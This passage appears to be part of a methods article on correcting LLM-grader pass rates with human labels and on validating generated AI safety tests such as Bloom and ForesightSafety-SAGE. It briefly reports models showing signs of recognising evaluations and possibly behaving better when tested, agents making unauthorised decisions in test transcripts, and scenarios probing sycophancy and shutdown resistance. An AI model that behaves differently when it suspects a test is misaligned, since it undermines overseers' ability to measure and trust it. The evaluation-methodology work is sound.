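2. People judge a random sample of the same items without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the team subtracts the grader's verdict from the human verdict on each sampled item and averages the differences.
4. The team adds this average to the grader's pass rate from step 1.

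corrected rate = grader's pass rate on all items + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) in the sample

If people rated every item, their pass rate would equal the grader's pass rate plus the average difference between their ratings and the grader's. Only that difference is unknown, and a random sample estimates it without bias, whatever mistakes the grader makes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, named the general method and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. They note that for a simple average, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in surveys.

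Suppose a grader passes 9,400 of 10,000 items (94%), and people rate a random sample of 400:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 340 | 8 | 348 |
| Person: fail | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

The difference is +1 for 8 items, −1 for 36 and 0 for the rest, so the average is (8 − 36)/400, or −7 percentage points. The corrected validity rate is 94 − 7 = 87%.

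The variance of the differences is 44/400 − 0.07² = 0.1051. The standard error is therefore √(0.1051/400), or 1.62 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 90%. Treating the grader's 10,000 verdicts as correct would give a wrong estimate of 94%, with an interval of only half a point either way.

The standard error of 1.62 points applies to these 10,000 items. If the team wants the rate for everything the pipeline might write, the grader's pass rate is also an estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for this by adding the variance of the grader's pass/fail verdicts, divided by the number of graded items, to the squared standard error. This raises the standard error to 1.64 points.

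The correction adjusts the overall validity rate but leaves the grader's verdicts on individual items unchanged. A validity rate of 87% means about 1,300 items are defective, but the grader failed only 600 items, of which about 400 are really defective. About 900 defective items therefore remain among those it passed. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in a rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a grader that made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but these shifted the measured rate by only 4 points.

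### Why 89% agreement saves so little work

The human labels alone also give a validity rate of 87% (348 out of 400), with a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/400), or 1.68 percentage points. Adding the 10,000 automatic verdicts reduces the standard error only to 1.62 points, although the grader and the raters agreed on 356 of the 400 items (89%).

Most of that agreement comes from items that both passed. What determines the saving is how well the grader's verdict predicts the human one, which the squared correlation, ρ², measures. It is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the grader's verdicts account for:

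ρ² = (340 × 16 − 36 × 8)² / (348 × 52 × 376 × 24) = 0.16

The grader's verdicts are somewhat informative, since people passed 90% of the items it passed and only 33% of those it failed. But it missed 36 of the 52 defects, so most defects go undetected until a person checks the items.

With a worse grader, the basic correction can make the estimate less precise. A grader that rejected 13% of items at random would have a pass rate similar to the human raters', but its verdicts would only add noise. The standard error would rise to about 2.4 points, and the team would do better to ignore the grader.

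### Giving the grader less weight

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all items − grader's pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The grader's results help detect an unlucky sample. If the grader passes 94% of the sample but only 92% of all items, the sample probably contains too few bad items, and the estimate should come down. In the example, both rates are 94%, so the estimate is 87% at every weight, and the weight affects only the standard error. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased.

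For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is roughly the human pass rate among items the grader passed minus the rate among those it failed. Here that is 340/376 − 8/24, or 0.57. The human pass rate is therefore 57 percentage points higher for items the grader passed, whereas the basic correction treats the difference as 100 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula, which also multiplies by the share of items that people haven't rated, lowering the weight to 0.55.

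The standard error is then 1.54 points. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would achieve the same precision without a grader, where n is the number of items that people rated and N is the total:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

With n = 400 human labels and N = 10,000 automatically graded items, optimal weighting gives estimates about as precise as 474 human labels would give alone. It makes better use of the automatic grades than the basic correction does, but the gain is only 74 labels.

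According to *PPI++*, this kind of tuning is "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone. That holds for large samples. With a small sample, the team has to estimate the weight from only a few labels, and Arawjo cites work in which the correction sometimes did worse than human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and reports no corrected statistics below 15. A check of test items probably needs more, because 30 labels from the example set would include only about four rejections.

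Perfect agreement in a small sample causes another problem. If the grader matches people on all 30 items, every difference is zero, so the formula treats the grader as infallible. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the sample, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them.

### Working backwards from the grader's error rates

An older correction comes from medical screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automatic graders. The correction uses the grader's *sensitivity*, which is the share of valid items it passes (here 340/348, or 0.977), and its *specificity*, which is the share of defective items it fails (here 16/52, or 0.308).

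If the true validity rate is θ, the grader passes θ × sensitivity of the items correctly and (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Setting the sum equal to its observed pass rate and solving for θ gives:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.248/0.285, which is again 87%. But the standard error is far larger:

| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would give the same precision alone |
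|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.68 points | 400 |
| Basic correction | 1.64 points | 421 |
| Best weight | 1.54 points | 474 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9 points | 74 |

Rogan–Gladen does so badly partly because it uses the 400 labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, though the same labels also estimate the validity rate directly. Dividing by 0.285 also multiplies any error in the numerator by 3.5. If the grader had passed 92% of all items instead of 94%, the weighted estimate would fall from 87% to 86%, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate would fall to 80%. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the basic correction unless the grader is perfect.

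They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Two graders predicted the votes, and the team used a random 10% of the human votes to correct the graders, repeating this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 in width with Rogan–Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 with the best weight. But each 10% sample had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the ordinary formula. The graders seem to have added nothing, which fits their poor error rates on these votes.

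An advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled items don't have to be a random sample of the whole set. When defects are rare, a team can collect extra defective items to measure specificity, or reuse error rates measured earlier. But unlike the other methods, Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled items as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured these rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments from scientific reviews, used them to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

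Rogan–Gladen can also produce impossible rates. For one film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, however well the team knows the grader's error rates.

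Reusing error rates is especially risky when a team compares generators. Suppose 87% of the items from both generator A and generator B are valid. The grader catches 31% of A's defective items, as in the example, but 60% of B's. It therefore passes 94% of A's items and 90% of B's, which makes B look 4 points worse. If the team then uses A's error rates to correct B's pass rate, the result is 74%, and the false gap grows to 13 points below A's 87%.

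Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure with real answers. Two graders were much better at judging one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Sharing the error rates between the models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 each time. Separate measurement removes much of the saving from reusing them.

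### How many human labels does a given grader save?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan a study before anyone rates an item. The grader judges all N items and people judge n of them. Kim uses a *doubly robust* estimator to combine the verdicts, which allows some items to have a higher chance of human review than others. The estimator first predicts each item's human verdict from the grader's verdict. For each item that a person reviews, it subtracts the prediction from the human verdict, divides the difference by the item's chance of review, and adds the result to the prediction. The difference for an item with a one-in-ten chance therefore counts ten times. If every item has the same chance and the prediction is the grader's verdict itself, the result is essentially the basic correction.

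The name comes from research on missing data, where such an estimator is valid if either the predictions or the assumed chances are right. Here the team knows the chances are right because it sets them, so the estimator is valid even if the predictions are poor.

Suppose the team wants the precision that n* human labels would give on their own. Kim's formula is:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

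The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N items, and the rest is the penalty for relying on the grader for most of them. Solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's main case, the target is the precision that 200 human labels alone would give, ρ² is 0.70 and the grader judges 2,000 items. The formula gives 2,000 × 0.3/(10 − 0.7), or 65 human labels. However many items the grader judges, the number can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, because the grader accounts for 70% of the variation in human verdicts and the team has to learn about the other 30% from people.

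| ρ² | Human labels needed for the precision of 200, with 2,000 items graded | Floor with unlimited grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 171 | 168 |
| 0.40 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 20 |

Improving the grader therefore helps much more than grading more items. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a related result that, if a grader that scores answers is only as accurate as the model it judges, correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

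The plan's weak point is ρ², which the team has to guess or estimate from a pilot. If a pilot of 50 items gives 0.70, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.82. At 0.53, the team would need 99 labels. If it collected only 65, it would get the precision of about 133 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value for ρ².

A grader may also predict human verdicts well for one type of item and badly for another. Kim's example has 500 items of each type, with a ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and the target is again the precision of 200 labels. The plan with the fewest labels uses 33 on the first type and 61 on the second, 94 in all. This split follows the rule that the rate of human review should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²). If the types also have different defect rates p, the review rate should also be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), as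 in Neyman allocation.

Kim contrasts this plan with one that needs 195 labels, but that one puts 150 of them on the type that the grader already predicts well. Reviewing both types at the same rate would take about 102 labels, so the optimal split saves only eight. Kim's comparisons with equal rates show savings of up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2% when it is 0.6 and 0.3. An unequal split is worthwhile if the team already knows where the grader is weak, but a large pilot to find out could use more labels than the split saves.

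### False findings from uncorrected verdicts

Many teams skip the correction because the grader agreed well with people in a small validation sample. Arawjo tested this practice by simulating comparisons between groups with no real difference, using graders with various biases and amounts of noise. A sound test should report a difference in 5% of these comparisons. With raw scores on rating scales, the rate of false findings was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

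A grader with little random noise agrees well with people and produces precise averages. If it is slightly more generous to one group than to the other, a statistical test will therefore detect that small difference in bias, which more noise would have hidden.

For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk of false findings, but they could still occur in about 37% of comparisons at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Corrected versions of nine standard statistical tests each kept the rate near 5% across more than 2,000 simulated scenarios, as long as people had labelled a random sample.

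Arawjo also gives an example using 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models agreed well with human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa was 0.66), but the uncorrected model scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, being busy. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples for human labelling, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time. The uncorrected test would have found one every time, since choosing different essays for human review doesn't change the models' scores.

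From the simulations, Arawjo derives two rules of thumb for when a grader is worth the trouble:

- If ρ² is below 0.2, the gain is too small and unreliable to justify using the grader.
- At 0.4 or more, the grader is worthwhile, because the human labels then do the work of about 1.5 times as many.

For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of roughly 0.43 and 0.6. The grader in the 10,000-item example, with a ρ² of 0.16 and a kappa of 0.37, fails the first rule. Kim is less strict, arguing that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of human reviews. The formulas support this, but Arawjo's rule also accounts for the cost of building a grader and the risk that a small gain won't appear in practice. If the grader has already run and each label takes an expert an hour, a gain in precision equivalent to 74 extra labels could still be useful.

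Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the same danger on a larger scale. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks, such as identifying a text's political position. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups with both the human labels and the models' labels. The larger models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

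Accurate labels didn't prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model scored 0.93 on F1, a measure of accuracy, but its labels still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well the human raters agreed with each other, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions. The models are old now, and newer ones should make fewer labelling errors. But even a few errors can lead to wrong conclusions if they affect one group more than another.

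The paper calls this "LLM hacking" because researchers can also do it on purpose. By choosing among the models and a few prompts, researchers could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed. A team comparing generators could do the same by trying several grading prompts and reporting only the one that favours its own pipeline. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

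Their results on correction are less encouraging than Arawjo's. Mixing human labels with uncorrected machine labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Two correction methods reduced these sharply, one to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

In theory, a correction with the right weight should do at least as well as human labels alone. It probably fell short because the models' labels only weakly predicted the human ones on many tasks, and because estimating the correction from limited data added error. For a validity rate, it is therefore worth also calculating the estimate from human labels alone, and using the grader only if it narrows the interval.

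### Random selection and separate tuning

The basic correction assumes that the grader's average error in the sample matches its average error everywhere else, so the team has to choose the sample at random. Suppose that raters in the 10,000-item example are confused by half of the 36 defective items that the grader passed, and skip them. The average difference shrinks from −7 points to −2.6, and the corrected rate rises to 91%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they tried, including using human labels alone, was biased when an item's chance of being labeled depended on what its label would be.

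Items can have unequal chances of selection if the team sets those chances and weights the results to account for them, as the doubly robust estimator does. A team can also compare the sample with the full set. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, drew 200 of 1,534 tasks at random and found errors in 68 (34%). The sample's mix of difficulty levels and databases did not differ significantly from the benchmark's. Such a comparison can reveal a skewed sample, but it can't rule out bias in features that nobody measured.

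The raters shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, because the correction counts only the disagreements they record. In a sample of 400, each item that a rater passes only because the grader did raises the estimated pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The raters' own mistakes also affect the result, since the method estimates how these raters would have judged all the items.

The team must also use different items to tune the grader and to calculate the correction. Arawjo warns that even glancing at the disagreements and adjusting the prompt breaks this rule. In an extreme case, the team might edit the prompt until the grader rejects the 36 defective items it had passed in the sample but grades every other item as before. The only remaining disagreements would be the 8 items it wrongly fails, so the correction would add 2 points instead of subtracting 7. The team would report a validity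 rate of about 96%, when the true rate is 87%.

Setting aside some labels for tuning leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every label for both, provided the grader learns from labelled examples. The team divides the labelled items into several parts, trains a version of the grader on all but one part, and measures its errors on the part it hasn't seen. It repeats this for each part, so no version of the grader is tested on labels it was trained on. In the paper's experiments, this was consistently more powerful than reserving a fixed share of the labels for training. The method suits graders that can be retrained automatically. A person who rewrites the prompt by hand will remember the other items, so a separate tuning set is safer in that case.

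## How are items checked when there is no source document?

Human verdicts can correct an automatic grader only if people have something to judge each item against. In a reading test they can use the passage, but tests of behaviour usually have none. A researcher who wants to know whether a model flatters its users, or resists being shut down, writes a description of the behaviour, and a language model turns it into scenarios. The description then serves as the source, and an item is faithful if its scenario fits it.

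Besides fitting the description, the scenario has to be believable and give the model a real chance to show the behaviour or avoid it. One behaviour described in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a set of generated safety tests for AI agents (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), is relying on false or one-sided information without checking it. In a scenario written for this description, an assistant handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the records show that the fire-safety inspection is still pending. A simulated user keeps pressing the assistant to close the permit. The table shows how three invented changes would affect the item.

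| Version | Fits the description | Tests the behaviour | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The records agree with the summary | No | No | Yes |
| The user points out that the records contradict the summary | Yes | Barely, because the user has done the checking | Yes |
| The tool that closes the permit is called "close_without_checking" | Yes | Doubtful, because the name gives the test away | No |

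### Templates and what they guarantee

BigToM is an early example of this kind of check. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* to test whether a model can work out what another person believes. They began with a causal template, a list of slots linked by cause and effect. In the template, a character wants something, sees something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence, and a program combined the sentences into stories.

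In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor should believe the pitcher holds almond milk if the story includes the sentence in which she sees the swap, and oat milk if it includes the sentence in which she doesn't. The program made 25 versions of each of 200 filled templates, or 5,000 items, by choosing different sentences. The answer key follows from these choices, provided that GPT-4 filled the slots properly.

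Two of the authors checked 100 of the filled templates in all their versions, 2,500 items in total. For each template, they judged whether the story followed the assigned structure (yes or no) and whether it tested the desired behaviour (from 1 to 5). They gave one verdict per template, so the sample is closer to 100 independent items than to 2,500.

The two authors agreed on structure for 93.94% of the templates. One said yes to 91.9% of them and the other to 96.0%. Those percentages fit 99 templates rather than 100. If 99 is right, one author rejected eight templates and the other rejected four, including three that both rejected. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.47, which is respectable with so few rejections. On the second question, the averages were 4.33 and 4.35, and both medians were 5. If at least half the templates scored 5, the rest must have averaged 3.7 or less, so a fair number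 were only middling tests of the behaviour. As authors, they may also have read some stories as intended rather than as written.

Gandhi and colleagues then asked 200 people on Prolific to rate 200 of the items, along with 50 from a crowd-written test called SocialIQa and 50 that researchers had written. Each item got 20 ratings on whether it was easy to understand, whether the question and answers made sense, and whether the correct answer was unambiguous. Averaged over the three questions, the generated items scored 1.15 points higher than the crowd-written items and 0.26 points higher than the researchers' items. The gap with the crowd-written items was largest on ambiguity, at 1.54 points.

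This is good evidence that the items were clear, but nobody asked these participants whether an item tested reasoning about beliefs. They also saw only the simplest type, in which the story states what the character saw and the question asks what the character believes. In the hardest type, the story states what the character did, and the reader has to infer the belief. A separate group of 20 people matched the key on only 82% of those items when the character knew about the change and 72% when the character didn't. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had found out. If so, some of these items aren't fully answerable, and a model that misses the key may not have reasoned badly.

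An item can follow its template and still have a disputable answer. In one published item, Azola is expecting a book. Wind blows the package off her doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with a package that contains a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original package. The question is whether she believes "the package" contains the book or a scarf, and the keyed answer is the scarf. The story follows the template, since only someone who knew about the swap would go looking for the original. But the package she is now holding contains the book, so a reader could defend either answer.

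### Thirteen objections, none of them shared

Jia and colleagues used a looser specification. For each of 16 kinds of risk, they wrote a page or so on how the failure happens, what the agent may and may not do, what safe and risky conduct look like, what pressure the simulated user applies and how to judge the result. Experts then wrote seven full scenarios for each kind of risk. GPT-5.4 used the specification and these examples to write 100 more per kind, which Claude Opus 4.7 and a set of rules filtered down to 60. This left 960 generated scenarios, in addition to the 112 written by experts.

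Two students with a background in AI reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios, ten for each kind of risk. They rated each from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- Risk label: whether the scenario matches the kind of risk it is supposed to test (average 4.28).
- Realism: whether the role, task, pressure and consequences are plausible and coherent (4.31).
- Tool design: whether the tools suit the task and offer clear safe and risky courses of action (4.73).

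The first criterion directly checks fidelity to the specification, and the third partly checks whether the scenario can distinguish safe conduct from unsafe. A scenario passed if all three ratings were at least 3. Of the 320 verdicts, 307 were passes (95.9%), and the two raters agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

There were 13 failing verdicts and 13 disagreements, so the two raters never rejected the same scenario. Gwet's AC1 would be about 0.91, but kappa is zero or slightly below. The pass rate is 91.9% if one objection is enough to fail a scenario, and 100% if it takes two. With so few rejections, the lack of overlap could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that the raters could recognise the same faults.

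They also worked fast. Each spent two hours in total, which left 45 seconds per scenario to read the role, task, records and tools and give three ratings. That is enough time to notice a confusing role or an obviously wrong label, the most common complaints, but probably not enough to work out whether an agent could fail the test for an innocent reason.

The sample wasn't random either, though drawing ten scenarios per risk at random would have taken no more work. Jia and colleagues chose the ten by their order after filtering and don't say what determined that order. If it reflected the filter's scores, the raters saw the best sixth of the set, and the other 800 scenarios may be worse.

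In a separate check, four raters judged whether agents had behaved safely in 160 finished episodes. Two raters judged each episode, and they agreed on 80%. If they called about half the episodes unsafe, kappa would be about 0.6, which would be much better evidence of a shared standard than the 91.9% for scenarios. Individual raters agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict 78.1% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But this check tests how agents' behavior was graded, and a grader can judge an episode correctly even if its scenario tests the wrong thing.

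### What Bloom's hand labels tested

The same distinction matters for Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model reads the researcher's description of a behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure. Second, it writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour. Third, it runs each scenario with the tested model, acting as the user and simulating any tool results. Fourth, a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

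To check the grader, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.75 for the next, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, it was only 0.23 for the weakest, so the choice of grader matters a great deal.

With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The true figure for typical transcripts is probably towards the lower end, because the team chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the grading prompts by studying the mistakes of these Claude models. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, about three each, which is too few to show whether the grader is good at one behaviour and poor at another.

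The labels recorded how much of the behaviour each transcript contained, but not whether the scenario matched the description. One of Bloom's behaviours is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Suppose the tool writes a scenario in which a novelist wants help with a character who talks to a dog by telepathy. The tested model helps, and a person and the grader agree on a score of 1. But the scenario contained no delusion to encourage, so the low score doesn't show that the model would avoid encouraging one.

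Such items would distort the result without lowering the correlation. If 30 out of 100 scenarios give the model no occasion for the behaviour, and it shows the behaviour in half of the others, the measured rate is 35% instead of 50%. Bloom's grader also scores each transcript for lack of realism and for invalidity as a test, but the 40 hand labels didn't cover those scores. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to read sample scenarios and adjust the settings before a large run. This is a sensible human check of fidelity, but it doesn't produce a validity rate that others can inspect.

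### Models altered on purpose

The Bloom team's other test, which does involve the scenarios, used ten odd behaviours, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. For each behaviour, the team instructed a Claude model to act that way, then ran 50 scenarios on this altered model and 50 on the ordinary one. They repeated this three times and hid the instructions from the grader. The altered model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten behaviours. By Anthropic's figures, the rate of defending objects rose from near 0% to about 70%, and the rate of deferring to users rose from about 0% to about 44%.

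This result would be unlikely if most scenarios had missed their target, because the altered model would have had little chance to do what it had been told. The check therefore tests the scenarios, conversation and grading together, which hand labels on finished transcripts can't do. It also needs no human raters, so a team can repeat it for every new behaviour.

The test with altered models is weaker evidence about individual items. When an altered model defers to users in 44% of the transcripts, the other 56% could be scenarios with nothing to defer about, cases where the model ignored its instructions, or grading errors. Someone has to read those transcripts to find out. The altered models were also very different from the ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show that Bloom can detect a small difference between two released models.

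The test is also limited because the team instructed each altered model with the same description that Bloom used to write the scenarios. If a researcher describes self-preservation so broadly that it includes any question about a planned shutdown, the altered model will ask such questions, the scenarios will elicit them, and the grader will count them. The test will then separate the two models easily, even if the description poorly captures the behaviour that worried the researcher. Only a person who compares the scenarios with the original concern can catch that mismatch.

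The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about as high as the altered one. The team read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model does promote itself. That may be right, but the scores would look the same if the scenarios or the grader counted ordinary helpfulness as self-promotion. Labels from people who didn't know which model was which would help settle this.

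Bloom's experiments also show that a scenario that looks good on paper can make a poor test. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, and four different models played the user in separate runs. One behaviour tested was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points with the other three. Raters who check only the written scenario would miss this, so they need to read some finished conversations too.

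Reviewers also need to look at the set as a whole. When different models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more Democratic than any other model's. Even if each question fits the description, the two sets would put different pressure on the tested model.

### Realistic to whom?

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful checks of realism in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They gave a language model 30 user profiles, each combining a vulnerability, such as psychosis or depression, with an aim, such as getting approval for a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Then 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 single exchanges, scoring the user's message for realism from 1 to 5 and the chatbot's reply for risk from 1 to 10.

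The average realism rating was 4.15. Doctors called 80% of the messages broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% clearly artificial. They saw one exchange at a time, so their ratings apply to individual messages. A conversation can seem contrived even if each message in it sounds natural.

The doctors didn't know which vulnerability or aim each message was meant to express. This kept the profile from influencing their view of the reply, but it also meant they couldn't judge whether the message fitted the profile. A message could sound like a real person but not like someone with mania. The best evidence on fidelity comes from a comparison in which the simulated users had the same six aims but no mental health problem. The chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning with these users, so the vulnerabilities did affect the conversations. It is still unknown whether each vulnerability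 came across as the intended condition.

A simple way to find out would be to show raters a message or conversation without its labels and have them pick the vulnerability and the aim from the lists, like answering a question without seeing the key. This would also work for the 16 kinds of risk in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, where the raters judged labels they had already been given. A wrong choice would not necessarily mean that the scenario is faulty, because two categories can overlap.

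Automatic graders tend to be generous about realism. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents take on particular job tasks. They used the scenarios to classify risks rather than to test models, but the check is the same. Forty-five workers across ten jobs each rated ten scenarios about their own job, and Gemini 3 Flash rated all 8,356.

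| Rating from 1 to 5 | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connected to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Original | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rare | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The two columns cover different sets. The workers produced 450 ratings, but everyone in a job saw the same ten scenarios, so they covered only about 100 scenarios. Some of the gap could come from the choice of jobs, and comparing the grader's scores on those same scenarios would remove that doubt. Still, a grader that averages 4.81 out of 5 gives nearly everything top marks, so it can do little to identify implausible cases. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-4o re-rate 370 scenarios. Its plausibility ratings fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence because almost every score is positive.

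The tested model also sees the scenario, and it may behave better than it otherwise would if it recognises a test. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of knowing they were being evaluated. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no such case in their conversations, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Human raters may miss clues that a model could use to recognise a test. In two of the transcripts that Jia and colleagues publish, the agent makes an unauthorised decision by calling a tool named "generated_risky_decision_tool". No real hospital or software company would give a tool that name, yet the human raters scored tool design higher than any other criterion. Raters should therefore see exactly what the tested model receives, including tool names and system prompts, and the form should include a question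 about whether any of it reveals that the scenario is a test.

### When people agree only modestly

In the clinical audit, the automatic grader's risk scores correlated at 0.49 with those of individual doctors, while two doctors' scores for the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The intraclass correlation, which unlike these figures also penalises differences in how strict each doctor was overall, was 0.31. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as a second doctor.

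If each doctor's score is a shared underlying view plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.41 between two doctors would mean that each doctor's scores correlate with the shared view at √0.41, or 0.64. The grader's correlation with that view would be 0.49/0.64, or 0.77, which is higher than a single doctor's.

But only 104 exchanges had ratings from two doctors, so the 0.41 has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. At the lower end, the same calculation gives the grader a perfect score. At the upper end, it gives the grader 0.65 and a single doctor 0.75. The grader could therefore be better than one doctor or somewhat worse, but the 0.49 does not show that it is bad.

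The calculation also assumes that the doctors share a view. They may disagree because they were careless, because the instructions were vague, or because some think that comforting a distressed person is good care and others think it feeds the problem. Adding raters will average out carelessness but won't resolve a real difference of opinion, and the average may then be a position nobody holds. Having some raters score the same items again a few weeks later would help separate these causes. The problem is noise if raters contradict their own earlier scores. If their scores stay the same but they still disagree with each other, the description probably leaves something open, and the team should rewrite it or report the split.

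When the problem is noise, the right fix depends on what the team wants to know. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.31, it takes about nine doctors per exchange to reach 0.8. That is expensive if the team wants to decide which individual items to keep, but a team with only one or two ratings per item shouldn't delete items based on them.

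Averages over many items require much less agreement between raters than judgments of single items do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated answers from 25 models for qualities such as caution and boldness. Agreement on single answers was about as low as among the doctors, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. But each model's average was based on around 37 ratings, and the reliability of those averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. Averages at the upper end of that range are good enough to show broad differences between models, but not to rank close competitors.

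Human ratings are still needed even though people agree with each other far less than model graders do, because only human ratings can reveal a bias that the graders share. In the clinical audit, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.91 in their overall risk scores for whole conversations. Some of that consistency may come from shared habits. Contreras found that graders' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people, who were apparently reacting to padding as well as length. When the quality rated was how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' descriptions of themselves matched the graders' ratings (0.53) better than people's (0.18). This last result comes from one test with 25 models and could be due to chance.

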